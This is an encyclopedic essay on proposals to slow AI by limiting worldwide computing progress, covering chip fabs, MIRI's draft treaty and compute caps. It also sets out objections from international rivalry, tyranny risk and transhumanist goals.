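# Global public control of computing progress as a way to slow AI: the case against it and the transhumanist objections

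## What is in dispute and where it began

Global public control of computing progress is the proposal that governments should jointly slow the growth of computing power in order to delay advanced artificial intelligence. "Public" control means binding limits imposed by governments or an international body, as opposed to voluntary restraint by companies. Supporters fear AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) and, even more, superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly all of those tasks). They regard such systems as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. AI runs on computers, so slower growth in computing power should allow more time to make it safe.

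### Computing progress and Moore's law

Computing progress is growth in what computers can do for a given cost. It happens when engineers design better chips, manufacturers build more of them and so lower the price of each, and programmers find algorithms that reach the same result with fewer calculations. These gains multiply, so with twice as many chips, each twice as fast, and software that needs half the calculations, the world can do eight times as much as before. A freeze on chips stops the first two kinds of progress but not the third. One factual question on which the two sides disagree is how far better algorithms alone could advance AI.

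Moore's law is much narrower than people often suppose. It is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, and it is named after Gordon Moore, who later cofounded Intel. His original graph, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks reproduces, shows the number of components on an integrated circuit, not the quality of software or the number of chips in the world. The trend is not a law of nature, and chipmakers have kept it going by spending heavily on each new generation. Writers on the future of technology tend to use the term loosely. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes 2007), for instance, applies it to a doubling of computing power every 18 months "for the last century", although integrated circuits go back only to the late 1950s. That may be roughly right for computing in general, but it is a different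 claim, and a policy that stopped transistors from shrinking would not automatically end the wider trend.

### What governments could limit, and for how long

A government that wanted to slow computing could limit research, chip manufacture or the use of compute. Compute means the number of calculations that go into training or running an AI system, or the hardware that performs them. Limits on research might mean refusing grants, licensing laboratories or restricting publication. Limits on manufacture would apply to fabs, the factories that make chips. Limits on use would cap how much compute anyone may devote to one purpose, for example by requiring a licence for any AI training run above a certain size.

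The choice of target matters because a fab, which is a very large building, is much easier to see than an idea for a better algorithm, which can sit in one person's notebook. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, focuses on fabs for this reason. It concerns whole brain emulation, also called uploading, which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer. It argues that emulation needs enormous computing power, which depends on Moore's law continuing. That requires ever more advanced fabs, which are expensive and which states, though not terrorists, could shut down. Global regulation of fabs could therefore delay emulation. The argument fails if any of these steps is wrong. For example, if existing chips were enough with cleverer software, regulating fabs would come too late.

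Proposals also differ in how long the restraint should last. Suppose the power of a chip doubles every 18 months. In 30 years it would double 20 times and grow about a millionfold. If a rule stretched the doubling time to three years, power would double only ten times in that period, growing about a thousandfold, and the millionfold gain would take 60 years. With a ten-year pause followed by a return to the old pace, the same gain would in theory take 40 years. But designs and know-how might build up during the pause and allow a sudden jump when it ended, which people in this debate call an overhang.

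Slowing computing progress would also do little against near-term risks. After three years of slower progress, chips would be as advanced as they would otherwise have been after 18 months, a delay of only a year and a half.

Relinquishment means giving up the development of a technology, either for a fixed period or permanently. A conditional pause falls between the two. Barten's forum post *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?* asks whether humanity should wait until the risks of AGI fall below a certain level. In the discussion that followed, Barten suggested a threshold of 1 percent for existential risk. A critic who had followed such debates since the 1990s replied that this was a nice slogan but hard to turn into rules, since even a rough consensus on what counts as "safe enough" would be very difficult to reach. This is a serious objection because if nobody can show that the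 condition has been met, a conditional pause becomes permanent relinquishment without anyone having chosen it.

Another question is how broad the limit should be. A limit on AI alone would spare weather forecasting, drug research and everything else that runs on fast chips, but inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from permitted work. Another participant in the discussion of Barten's post doubted that they could, arguing that nobody knows which line of research will lead to AGI, so a ban would have to cover AI research generally and perhaps some neuroscience too. A limit on all computing avoids most of that problem, because inspectors can count chips without asking what they are for, but it burdens every user of computers. The programmer Anthony Berglas accepted that burden when he proposed restricting computing in general.

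Others want to change the order in which knowledge arrives more than its overall speed. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) takes the suggestion that AI safety work should outpace AI capability work and extends it to philosophy and the social sciences. It treats faster technology as probably harmful on balance, with many exceptions, including the internet, which made Wikipedia possible.

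### Transhumanism

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome ageing, disease and other limits of human biology. Its adherents hope for much longer lives and sharper minds, and some hope to leave biology behind by uploading their minds to computers. The computer designer Danny Hillis said he was fond of his body but "if I can be 200 with a body of silicon, I'll take it". Several of these hopes, most obviously uploading, depend on cheap and plentiful computing, so a worldwide limit on chips would hinder the movement's own goals. Yet transhumanists have also thought about the dangers of future technology more than most people have. The Center on Long-Term Risk credits them with thinking about the future ahead of time but complains that they often want to accelerate it. Some transhumanists, called technoprogressives, want democratic public regulation of enhancing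 technologies and fair access to them.

### Bill Joy's essay

The dispute took its present shape in April 2000, when *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in which Bill Joy argued that humanity should give up some of its most promising lines of research. Joy was an unlikely person to make this case, because he was cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had helped design three families of microprocessor. He traced his unease to a 1998 conversation with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected people to merge with robots and become nearly immortal.

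Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, not just AI, because their products might one day copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, an engineered virus or a self-copying machine can multiply after its release. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy thought the new technologies would need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so a small group with the right knowledge could do enormous damage. Companies were also competing to develop them for profit, which made restraint harder than it had been in government weapons laboratories.

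Computing came in through the robots. Until 1999 Joy had expected Moore's law to run into physical limits around 2010. News of progress in molecular electronics, which builds circuits out of individual molecules, persuaded him that the trend could last another 30 years. By 2030, he predicted, computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which is the 20 doublings of the example above. He thought this enough for an intelligent robot, and from there only a small step to robots that make evolved copies of themselves. (Molecular electronics never displaced silicon. Chips went on improving without it.)

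Joy also took seriously a passage he found in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It predicts that people will hand more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. The passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw merit in the passage's reasoning.

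Joy considered other options before proposing his remedy. Escape into space would abandon most people, and the dangers might well follow those who left. Defensive shields seemed no better, because the nanotechnological immune system that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed for the planet might malfunction and attack the biosphere. Joy therefore proposed relinquishment, by which he meant limits on the pursuit of "certain kinds of knowledge". He did not ask for a cap on chips or computing power, and his essay treats Moore's law only as a forecast. The essay is therefore a precursor to the later proposals to regulate computing, which go beyond what Joy asked for.

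Joy's model was arms control. The United States had given up biological weapons unilaterally, and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons of 1972 and 1993 extended the principle to other countries. Joy held this up as a shining example, but Hughes points out that the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention. Joy recognised that a treaty would need enforcement. He called for verification on an unprecedented scale, online as well as at physical sites, and expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on colleagues where necessary.

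Joy wrote that, unlike uranium and plutonium, ideas need no mining or refining, and anyone can copy them freely. He meant this as a reason to act early, but it is just as good a reason to doubt that governments can control knowledge, his chosen target, at all, and to look for a target more like uranium. Advanced chips are a better candidate, since they come from a small number of very expensive factories.

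The essay divided technologists more over the remedy than over the danger. That October, Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that the developments were inevitable and that the right response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He took the risk seriously, and Joy quotes him as giving humanity only a "better than even chance of making it through". His reply depends on the developments being inevitable. If they are, relinquishment only leaves the technology to those who refuse to relinquish it, but Joy thought the history of biological weapons had already shown otherwise. Hillis told Joy over dinner that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

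Some of the controversy came from Joy's standing in the industry. An outside critic could easily have been dismissed as a Luddite, after the English textile workers who smashed machines, but the label fit Joy awkwardly and his readers disagreed about it. Hughes, who thought the dangers real, called the essay a "Luddite jeremiad", while a reply in the collection *The Invisible Future* granted that Joy was clearly no Luddite and compared him to Einstein and Oppenheimer, who had warned about nuclear technology from the inside. Even among transhumanists, the first response was not uniformly hostile. At least one reader, Smith (2000), had expected shallow cheerfulness from the magazine's cover but found the essay very thoughtful, according to *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Smith's message to the mailing list of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group.

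### The four objections

Opponents of worldwide control have four main complaints, and they do not all fit together comfortably.

The most common objection is that control would fail. Voters, politicians and companies like research because it brings jobs and cures, so they would never agree to have less of it. One critic argued in the discussion of Barten's post that even if they did agree, dissenting researchers would move to a country that had not ratified the treaty, or the work would continue in a secret military laboratory.

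Another complaint is that control would be tyrannical or ruinously costly. Limits that bind everyone need inspectors and police, and a world without faster computers gives up whatever growth they would have brought. Control could do this harm and still fail to work, and a participant in the same discussion feared a system that was "both repressive and ineffective".

Transhumanists object that if public control did slow AI, people alive today would die while waiting for technologies that might have saved them. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives this as a reason for speed on the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, though the same notes report Bostrom's opinion that faster progress in hardware is probably nothing to celebrate. A delay might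 also never end. In an interview described in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Bostrom called it unlikely but possible that fear of AI would stop humanity from ever building AGI, and thought that this would be a tragedy. Both objections apply only if control works, at least for a while.

The last complaint is that enough people already call for control, so one more advocate adds little. This leaves open whether control is a good idea. People who have followed the debate give very different accounts of how many already call for it. Barten wrote that everyone he had met either did not fear AI or trusted in a technical fix, and asked who else was on his side. The veteran of the 1990s debates answered that some kind of regulation had been the first thing many people suggested when they learned of the risks, and named Bostrom and the environmental writer Bill McKibben.

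## The case for limiting computing progress worldwide

In a paper written between 2009 and 2012, Anthony Berglas proposed restricting computing in general. He started from the difficulty of banning AI itself, which he compared to stopping the spread of knowledge. He thought that once the field came close to AGI, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could take the last step.

Chips are very hard to make because they need ultra-pure silicon, extremely precise machines and large teams of specialists, which nobody can put together in a garage. Berglas therefore proposed outlawing faster chips to "starve any Artificial Intelligence of computing power". *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes the passage at length. His model was the control of nuclear fuel. An atomic bomb is relatively easy to build for anyone who has enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but the fuel is hard to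 make, and governments control it fairly well. He answered people who would miss their faster computers by arguing that the public would refuse even a safe and affordable car that ran on plutonium, however much petrol cost, because nobody wants plutonium scattered throughout society.

He expected computers as powerful as the human brain very soon, so a freeze would not have been enough for him. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of ideas for dealing with dangerous AI, report that he also wanted to make new processors less powerful and destroy existing ones. They lend some support to his starting point by noting an argument that all attempts to draw a line between ordinary AI and AGI have failed.

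### What hardware contributes

The proposal rests on the premise that computing power can substitute for insight. A locksmith might know a trick for opening a four-digit combination lock, but a machine that tries a thousand combinations a second can get through all 10,000 in ten seconds. Similarly, building an AGI with little computing power requires a very good algorithm, which someone has to discover first. With more computing power, cruder algorithms would be enough, and these are presumably easier to find. Cheaper computing could therefore bring AGI nearer even in a year when nobody has a new idea.

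Whole brain emulation is the extreme case, since it would copy a brain without anyone having to understand how it thinks. Branwen cites estimates that this would take between 10¹⁸ and 10⁴³ calculations per second, depending on how much detail the copy must reproduce. If the trend at the time continued, supercomputers would reach the lower figure in 2019 and the higher one in 2111. An AGI designed from scratch might need as much as an emulation, or far less if programmers find shortcuts that evolution missed. Nobody knows how much less, which is the weak point of the premise.

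Hardware also affects what happens after someone has built an AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy name the pace of hardware development and the ease of modifying AGI minds as the two main influences on how suddenly AGIs would become powerful. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so the number of AGIs would depend largely on how many machines could run them. If chips were scarce and slow, the first AGIs would be few and slow, and people would have more time to notice mistakes.

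But the same premise can support the opposite policy. If AGI is safer on primitive hardware, perhaps researchers should build it as early as possible, before hardware improves, so that progress will be gradual. Sotala and Yampolskiy report this argument too. The choice between the two policies depends largely on whether governments can hold hardware back. If they cannot, waiting means AGI arrives when fast chips are widespread.

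### The argument from chip factories

Branwen, who came across Berglas's passage only after writing his own essay, tried to show that governments could do it. *Slowing Moore's Law* identifies two ways to stop progress in chips. If all research ended, manufacturers would remove the remaining inefficiencies and prices would soon level off. If research continued but the fabs disappeared, engineers would have to make chips by hand in small batches, and their discoveries would be of little use. Branwen concentrates on the fabs because there are so few.

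When Branwen wrote, fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing, and fewer still could handle the newest technology. The industry names each generation of chips after a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Twenty manufacturers could make chips at 130 nanometres, which was long outdated by 2012, but only five could make them at 20 or 22. Many well-known chip companies, such as ARM, design chips but own no factories. Branwen compares the industry to a bow tie, because many designers and suppliers feed a few factories whose products go to users everywhere, and he argues that a regulator should target those factories.

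The price of a fab explains much of this. Before adjusting for inflation, a fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $2 billion in 2004, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010. In 2012 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC put the cost of one of its plants at more than $9.3 billion. Another, due to start in 2015, was projected to cost over $26 billion, roughly the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. Branwen cites a rule of thumb, "Moore's Second Law", that the cost doubles every three or four years. His own figures imply a doubling about every seven years from 1998 to 2010, and only the projections for later plants bring the pace up to the rule. Costs were still clearly rising, and he thought a $100 billion fab was possible in the 2020s or 2030s.

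Branwen argues that large fabs have far too great an advantage for regulation to push manufacturers into many small plants, which would be harder to control. That could happen if large fabs were only slightly cheaper to run, but manufacturers get cheaper and more reliable the more they produce. This matters a great deal for chips, because one mistake among hundreds of steps can ruin the product. Small plants would each have less practice and would still need very expensive equipment. Even if manufacturers did scatter, their chips would cost more and improve more slowly, as the regulator intended.

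Branwen also examines accidents that disrupted the industry. In December 2010 a voltage dip interrupted power at a Toshiba memory plant for about 0.07 seconds and cut worldwide production of the type of memory made there by 7.5 percent for the quarter. In 2011 floods in Thailand struck the centre of a region that made a quarter of the world's hard drives. Until then the price of storage had halved about every year. Branwen predicted that this rate of improvement would resume from the higher post-flood prices, so that a dollar would buy about 79 gigabytes by August 2014, but it bought only 33.

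When the hard drive factories reopened after the flood, there was no burst of rapid catching up, even though researchers had kept working during the shortage. This is evidence against the fear of an overhang, but it is weaker than it looks. Hard drives are not processors, and mergers over the same period had reduced the industry to three manufacturers, who had less reason to undercut one another. The flood may have interrupted a trend that was about to slow down anyway.

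Branwen concludes that only states could exploit the weakness of the fabs. He rejects terrorism as ineffective and foolish. Fabs are large, isolated and cheap to guard compared with what they cost to build, and after an attack in one country the industry would rebuild elsewhere, delaying progress by years at most. States can pass laws and have the means to enforce them. A company could hardly break those laws in secret, since a fab may need 60 megawatts of electricity and more than 40 miles of pipes for purified water. Drug laboratories, by contrast, escape the police because they are small and use simple methods, some of them more than a century old.

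Branwen's most encouraging precedent is nuclear weapons. Early in the nuclear age, people widely expected many countries to get the bomb, yet 67 years after Hiroshima he counted only eight nuclear powers, and several countries had given up their weapons or programmes. The newer nuclear powers also tend to have crude bombs. He infers that states can suppress the most advanced version of a technology much more easily than a primitive one. That would help a regulator trying to stop Moore's law, who has to prevent only the next generation of chips.

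He was much less hopeful about the politics. He thought China, which was subsidising its own chip industry, was very unlikely to join such a plan, and he was practically certain that no country would ever bomb a fab to delay AGI. He also did not claim that governments should slow Moore's law. He wrote that this would take a very solid argument, "a case I cannot make nor will make here", and conceded that slower growth would itself cost lives. He assumed that someone else had made the case and asked only whether the policy could work. His aim was also narrower than Berglas's, because slower chips would mainly delay uploading and could let an AGI based on clever software arrive first.

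### An early verdict

Sotala and Yampolskiy were not persuaded by either writer. They class limits on hardware as a form of relinquishment, which they do not think is viable. They argue that no society has ever permanently given up a general technology with as many uses as AGI, and they see no theoretical reason to expect relinquishment to succeed in future. They generally support regulation because they think an arms race to build AGI would be one of the worst possible outcomes, but they are unsure what kind of regulation would work.

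Part of the disagreement is about how long a ban has to last. Branwen cited the end of China's great sea voyages in the fifteenth century and Japan's later suppression of firearms as proof that a determined state can reverse a technology. Sotala and Yampolskiy, who discuss the same two examples, answer that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. The bans did eventually end, but a ban that fails after a century could still satisfy someone who wants a few decades to make AI safe. The objection is much stronger against permanent relinquishment. Sotala and Yampolskiy also judge every kind of relinquishment in a single short paragraph, and they give Branwen's argument about the small number of fabs one sentence and no reply.

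Berglas, who had proposed the moratorium, had abandoned it by the time the survey appeared. According to a footnote in the survey, he had told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI. They do not give his reasons, so there is no argument to assess.

### Caps on computation

Later advocates revived the idea in a narrower form. They want to limit the computation that goes into AI systems and leave most other computing alone. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, proposed two caps in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. The first limits training, the process in which a system learns from data, to 10²⁷ operations in total. The second limits running the trained system to 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly what 100,000 of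 Nvidia's H100 AI chips can do. The second cap matters because a trained system can still become more powerful if its owner runs it faster or runs more copies of it together.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation to which Sotala belonged when the survey appeared. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, defined as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

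Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from AI calls for a worldwide limit. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent, and society does not tolerate anything like that risk from nuclear power stations. Nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe. If the United States stopped alone, they argue, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even a joint American and Chinese halt would probably buy only a couple of years unless the two countries enforced it everywhere else. They acknowledge that the political will for a worldwide limit does not exist, and that a limit would mean giving up some of the benefits of AI.

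The central rule bans training any AI with more than 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Some companies had already exceeded that limit, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, developers would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only approved methods. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Governments cannot recall models that are already public, so the draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations on any further training of them. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

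Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do than how much computation it uses, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. They describe their numbers as best guesses.

The draft also gives each country 120 days to find every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility, where inspectors could check its use. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would be over the limit. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with a hidden cluster just below the limit could break the ban only very slowly.

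Chip factories would stay open, but the coalition would track each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre and halt production wherever it could not track the chips. It could also cap the number of AI chips made each year to stop any country from stockpiling them and then leaving the treaty.

All this depends on the industry being as concentrated as Branwen said, and by 2025 it had become more so. He counted five manufacturers at the leading edge, but TSMC alone now makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. Most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI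 chips need. The main exception is China, which has begun to produce some notable AI chips with its own supply chain. This would matter less if China had signed the treaty than if the treaty were aimed at it.

### How much of computing the treaty would stop

MIRI's draft is much narrower than Berglas's moratorium in that coalition members could freely trade ordinary advanced chips, such as those in phones, among themselves. Scher and colleagues considered the harsher option of having governments dismantle existing AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would leave others plenty of time to intervene. They decided that monitoring would probably be enough and that the chips were too useful to lose. If monitoring proves impossible, their fallback is a ban on producing new AI chips, which is close to what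 Berglas wanted.

In another respect, the draft goes further than Berglas's hardware plan because it restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, after a little over four years developers could get the results of a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ operations from an unmonitored run of 10²². Sixteen H100s could do in a week what had previously taken them two years. Eventually home computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try. The coalition would therefore prohibit or supervise work on better training methods for general AI and on ways to spread training across many small sites.

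The treaty also restricts research into designing more efficient AI chips and improving how they are manufactured. This brings it back towards limiting computing progress in general. TSMC uses some of the same processes for AI chips and phone chips, so an improvement in making one is likely to help in making the other. A strict reading of this clause would hold back phones and laptops as well, and it may not be possible to slow AI chips for long without slowing other chips.

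Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last "potentially decades". They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and they prefer an agreement that leaders can end early to one that expires before the work is done. Their suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include a safety field with years of proven success, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. None of these conditions is defined numerically, so people may never agree on when AI is safe enough, which is also the difficulty with Barten's 1 percent threshold. The voting rules add to this difficulty because the United States and China could each veto changes to the limits, so either could keep them in place after the other had concluded that the danger was over.

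## The political and economic case against worldwide control

MIRI's treaty would begin with the United States and China holding back together. Many critics doubt that rivals could keep such an agreement, and some are more worried about what would happen if they did. Neither objection depends on transhumanist goals such as much longer lives or mind uploading.

### Rivalry between countries

Luke Muehlhauser made the argument from rivalry in 2012, when he headed the organisation now called MIRI. He agreed that restricting computing should delay AGI, but he thought a general limit on computing might be even harder to maintain than a ban on AGI research, because investments in computing and in AGI research pay off differently.

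Muehlhauser argued that computing progress has no natural stopping point, because a little more money always buys a little more power, for example by packing processor cores more tightly into a box. With AGI, by contrast, a country may reach a point where it has to spend a great deal before it gains any further economic or military advantage. Each country therefore benefits from taking computing slightly further than the others, and one that slows down soon falls behind. He concluded that only something like a world government could keep every country to a limit. He did not expect one within a century unless somebody used AGI to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and by then it would be too late to delay AGI.

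His premise applies better to buying chips than to improving them. A country can order more of today's chips, but to get a better generation it has to build a new fab, which it cannot do a little at a time. *Slowing Moore's Law* cites a 2017 estimate by the head of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries that a fab for 7-nanometre chips would cost $10 billion to $12 billion, and one for 5-nanometre chips $14 billion to $18 billion. Governments may therefore find it easier to hold back the next generation of chips than to cap the number of existing ones.

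One reply to Muehlhauser was that an alliance as large as NATO might be enough if it controlled the fabs, because other countries could not buy chips that the fabs did not make. But if the alliance stopped improving its chips, a rival five years behind that improved at the alliance's old pace would catch up in five years. The alliance would then have to resume or fall behind. It could delay this choice by refusing to sell chipmaking machines, though probably not for ever. Rivalry is therefore a strong argument against a permanent freeze by one bloc, but a much weaker one against a pause of a few years.

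A treaty that included the rivals would avoid this problem but create a temptation to cheat. In the discussion of *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?*, one participant argued that the more countries obey a treaty, the more any one of them gains by breaking it. Barten answered that the same is true of climate action and defence against a common enemy, yet countries manage some of each because they see that otherwise everyone loses. His other example, taxation, is less convincing, because a state can force its citizens to pay and nobody has that power over the United States or China. He also thought that countries unable to build AGI would have no reason to refuse a global treaty, so it would be much the same as a deal between the United States and China.

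The temptation to cheat also depends on what governments believe. Grace (2022) points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that nobody races to build a machine that would ruin its owner. She notes that countries have barely pursued human cloning, which she thinks would make them more competitive, even though they have no explicit agreement against it. She also doubts that economic incentives are as powerful as people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial disease was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

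Grace's argument supports a limit on superintelligence much more than a limit on computing. A government that expected superintelligence to kill everyone would have no reason to build it in secret. That government would still want faster chips for its weapons, weather forecasts and phones, because a faster chip does its owner no harm.

### World government and tyranny

For more on the difficulties, Muehlhauser referred readers to "The totalitarian threat", a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan asks why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century, which killed more than 100 million civilians, did not last longer. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime. The Soviet Union and Maoist China, he argues, changed because new leaders were unwilling to accept the consequences of continuing the old methods. Both regimes had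 been very secure under Stalin and Mao, even while millions starved, but they were vulnerable when power passed to new leaders. Senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and some lost faith in their own system before they came to lead it.

A regime can shield its future leaders from such comparisons by cutting itself off, as North Korea has done. But then it cannot borrow ideas from abroad, and it may fall so far behind that other countries can overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world state would have no richer neighbours to envy or fear, so it could stagnate indefinitely. Caplan thinks stagnation might even make it more stable, since avoiding all change is easier than working out which changes threaten the regime.

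This part of the argument applies to computing even without a world government. Isolation harms a dictatorship so much partly because technology elsewhere keeps improving. If every country stopped improving its chips, a dictatorship would have less to lose by staying isolated. A lasting freeze on all computing progress would help such regimes much more than a cap on the largest AI training runs would.

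Caplan worries less about surveillance, since past totalitarian regimes already caught their dissidents, than about technology that would remove their other weaknesses. Those regimes could not detect doubters inside the party, and he fears that brain scans or genetic tests would find them. He also fears life extension that would keep a dictator in power indefinitely. On his account, a political union that grew out of data-centre inspections might make tyranny last, though the inspections themselves would not. In his hypothetical environmental example, countries tire of separate treaties, sign a general one and put pressure on those that refuse. The agency they create ends up running much of the economy. An agency in charge of all chips could grow in the same way, since chips go into nearly everything, but one that licensed a few very large training runs would have less room to expand.

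Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years. He raises the estimate to 25 percent if the number of independent countries falls to one, and lowers it to 0.1 percent if the number does not fall.

He admits that these are guesses, and they do not fit well with his statement elsewhere in the chapter that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means a chance of more than half, a 25 percent risk under a single government would put his overall figure above 12 percent. For the overall risk to stay at 5 percent, the chance of a single world state can be no more than one in five. Perhaps he was also thinking of world governments that would leave some countries formally independent.

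The gap between Caplan's estimates for a single world state (25 percent) and for a world where the number of countries does not fall (0.1 percent) matters more here than his overall figure, because a treaty between independent countries does not reduce their number. If a treaty nevertheless made a single world state ten percentage points more likely, it would add at most 2.5 points to the risk of lasting totalitarianism on Caplan's figures. To offset this, if extinction and lasting totalitarianism were equally bad, the treaty would have to remove about a quarter of the 10 percent extinction risk that Scher and colleagues cite. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

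Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without decisive action. But he thinks people are too quick to believe that it is, and that many problems which once seemed intolerable turned out to be less bad than the cure. He quotes the journalist Robert Wright, who argued that it was worth letting international inspectors search a suspect's freezer for anthrax to avoid dying in a biological attack. Caplan calls this best-case thinking. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Bostrom says that the case for comprehensive surveillance and global governance is roughly as strong as the probability that civilisation is vulnerable in the way he fears.

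Bostrom also replied to Caplan directly, suggesting that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement does, and that a country with a breakthrough in AI might use it to subjugate the rest. Caplan answered that any world government would begin democratically but might decay, and that modern communications would stop a country from keeping such a breakthrough to itself long enough to do this. Bostrom's point about AI is a problem for opponents of control, because if AI could allow one country to rule the others, leaving it unrestricted also carries a risk of tyranny.

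Other writers share Caplan's concern but are less alarmed. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview, ranks the problem somewhat below the most pressing ones because several unlikely things would have to happen. A regime would have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. A world government would make the first step easier, since a regime could take it over. A contributor to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy guessed that the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two was far below 50 percent, even under a world government, but still found it worrying.

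The libertarian Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* raises an objection that would apply even to a mild and democratic world state. People who dislike a country's policies can leave, but nobody can move away from a world government. Supporters of control can hardly promise a country exempt from the rules, because AI developers could move there. This counts against any worldwide limit, however narrow or short, but it is much less serious if the limit affects a few thousand AI developers than if it affects everyone who buys a computer.

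### One authority or many

A world authority might also be bad at its job. In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, the legal scholar Lerner (2018) criticises "global governance", which covers treaties and looser arrangements between officials, companies and campaigners, as a response to existential threats. He expects countries to disagree about AI because some have much more to gain from it than others. He thinks people in a single institution tend to tell their superiors what they want to hear, so the institution may fix on one danger and miss another. It would also have no clear electorate to vote its leaders out. Lerner warns against exaggerating the risk of tyranny, but he fears that officials who believe they are saving humanity would override dissenters.

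Lerner prefers to have many groups at work because this raises the chance that one will succeed. If a team has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem, ten independent teams have about a 65 percent chance that at least one of them will solve it. This is a good reason to have many teams working on AI safety. But having more teams also raises the risk when a single failure is enough to ruin everyone. If ten independent laboratories each had a 10 percent chance of releasing an AI that destroyed humanity, the chance that at least one would do so is also about 65 percent. Only one country has to succeed in deflecting an asteroid, one of Lerner's examples, but every AI developer may have to succeed in preventing such a release.

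Lerner also doubted that governments could enforce a limit, because he thought AI experiments needed little money and small groups could carry them out unnoticed. This is no longer true of training the most powerful systems, although better algorithms could make it true again. As an alternative, he recommended voluntary guidelines for AI, like those biologists drew up for genetic engineering at the Asilomar conference in 1975. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that scientists could easily evade or ignore voluntary codes when there was so much money and prestige to be won.

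Most of Lerner's complaints are about an authority with broad discretion. A numerical cap requires less discretion, and countries can still compete below it, including over ways to make AI safe. His criticism applies more strongly to the part of MIRI's draft that requires inspectors to approve the methods developers use in medium-sized training runs. If the inspectors all made the same mistake, nobody would be allowed to try the better method.

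### How a limit could backfire

Some people who are worried about AI have opposed even asking governments to delay it. Barten wrote his post after a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, who feared that the demand would turn AI researchers against the people working on safety. Kokotajlo also thought useful regulations would be very hard to pass. If governments restricted AGI research while hardware kept improving, he expected AGI's eventual arrival to be more sudden and dangerous.

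The last point is an argument for limiting computing as well as AI research. Limiting hardware alone risks an overhang of better algorithms instead. Barten replied that an overhang matters only if the restraint ends before AI is safe and if progress would otherwise have been gradual. An overhang is therefore a greater risk for a short pause than for a long one, but rivalry becomes harder to contain the longer a limit lasts.

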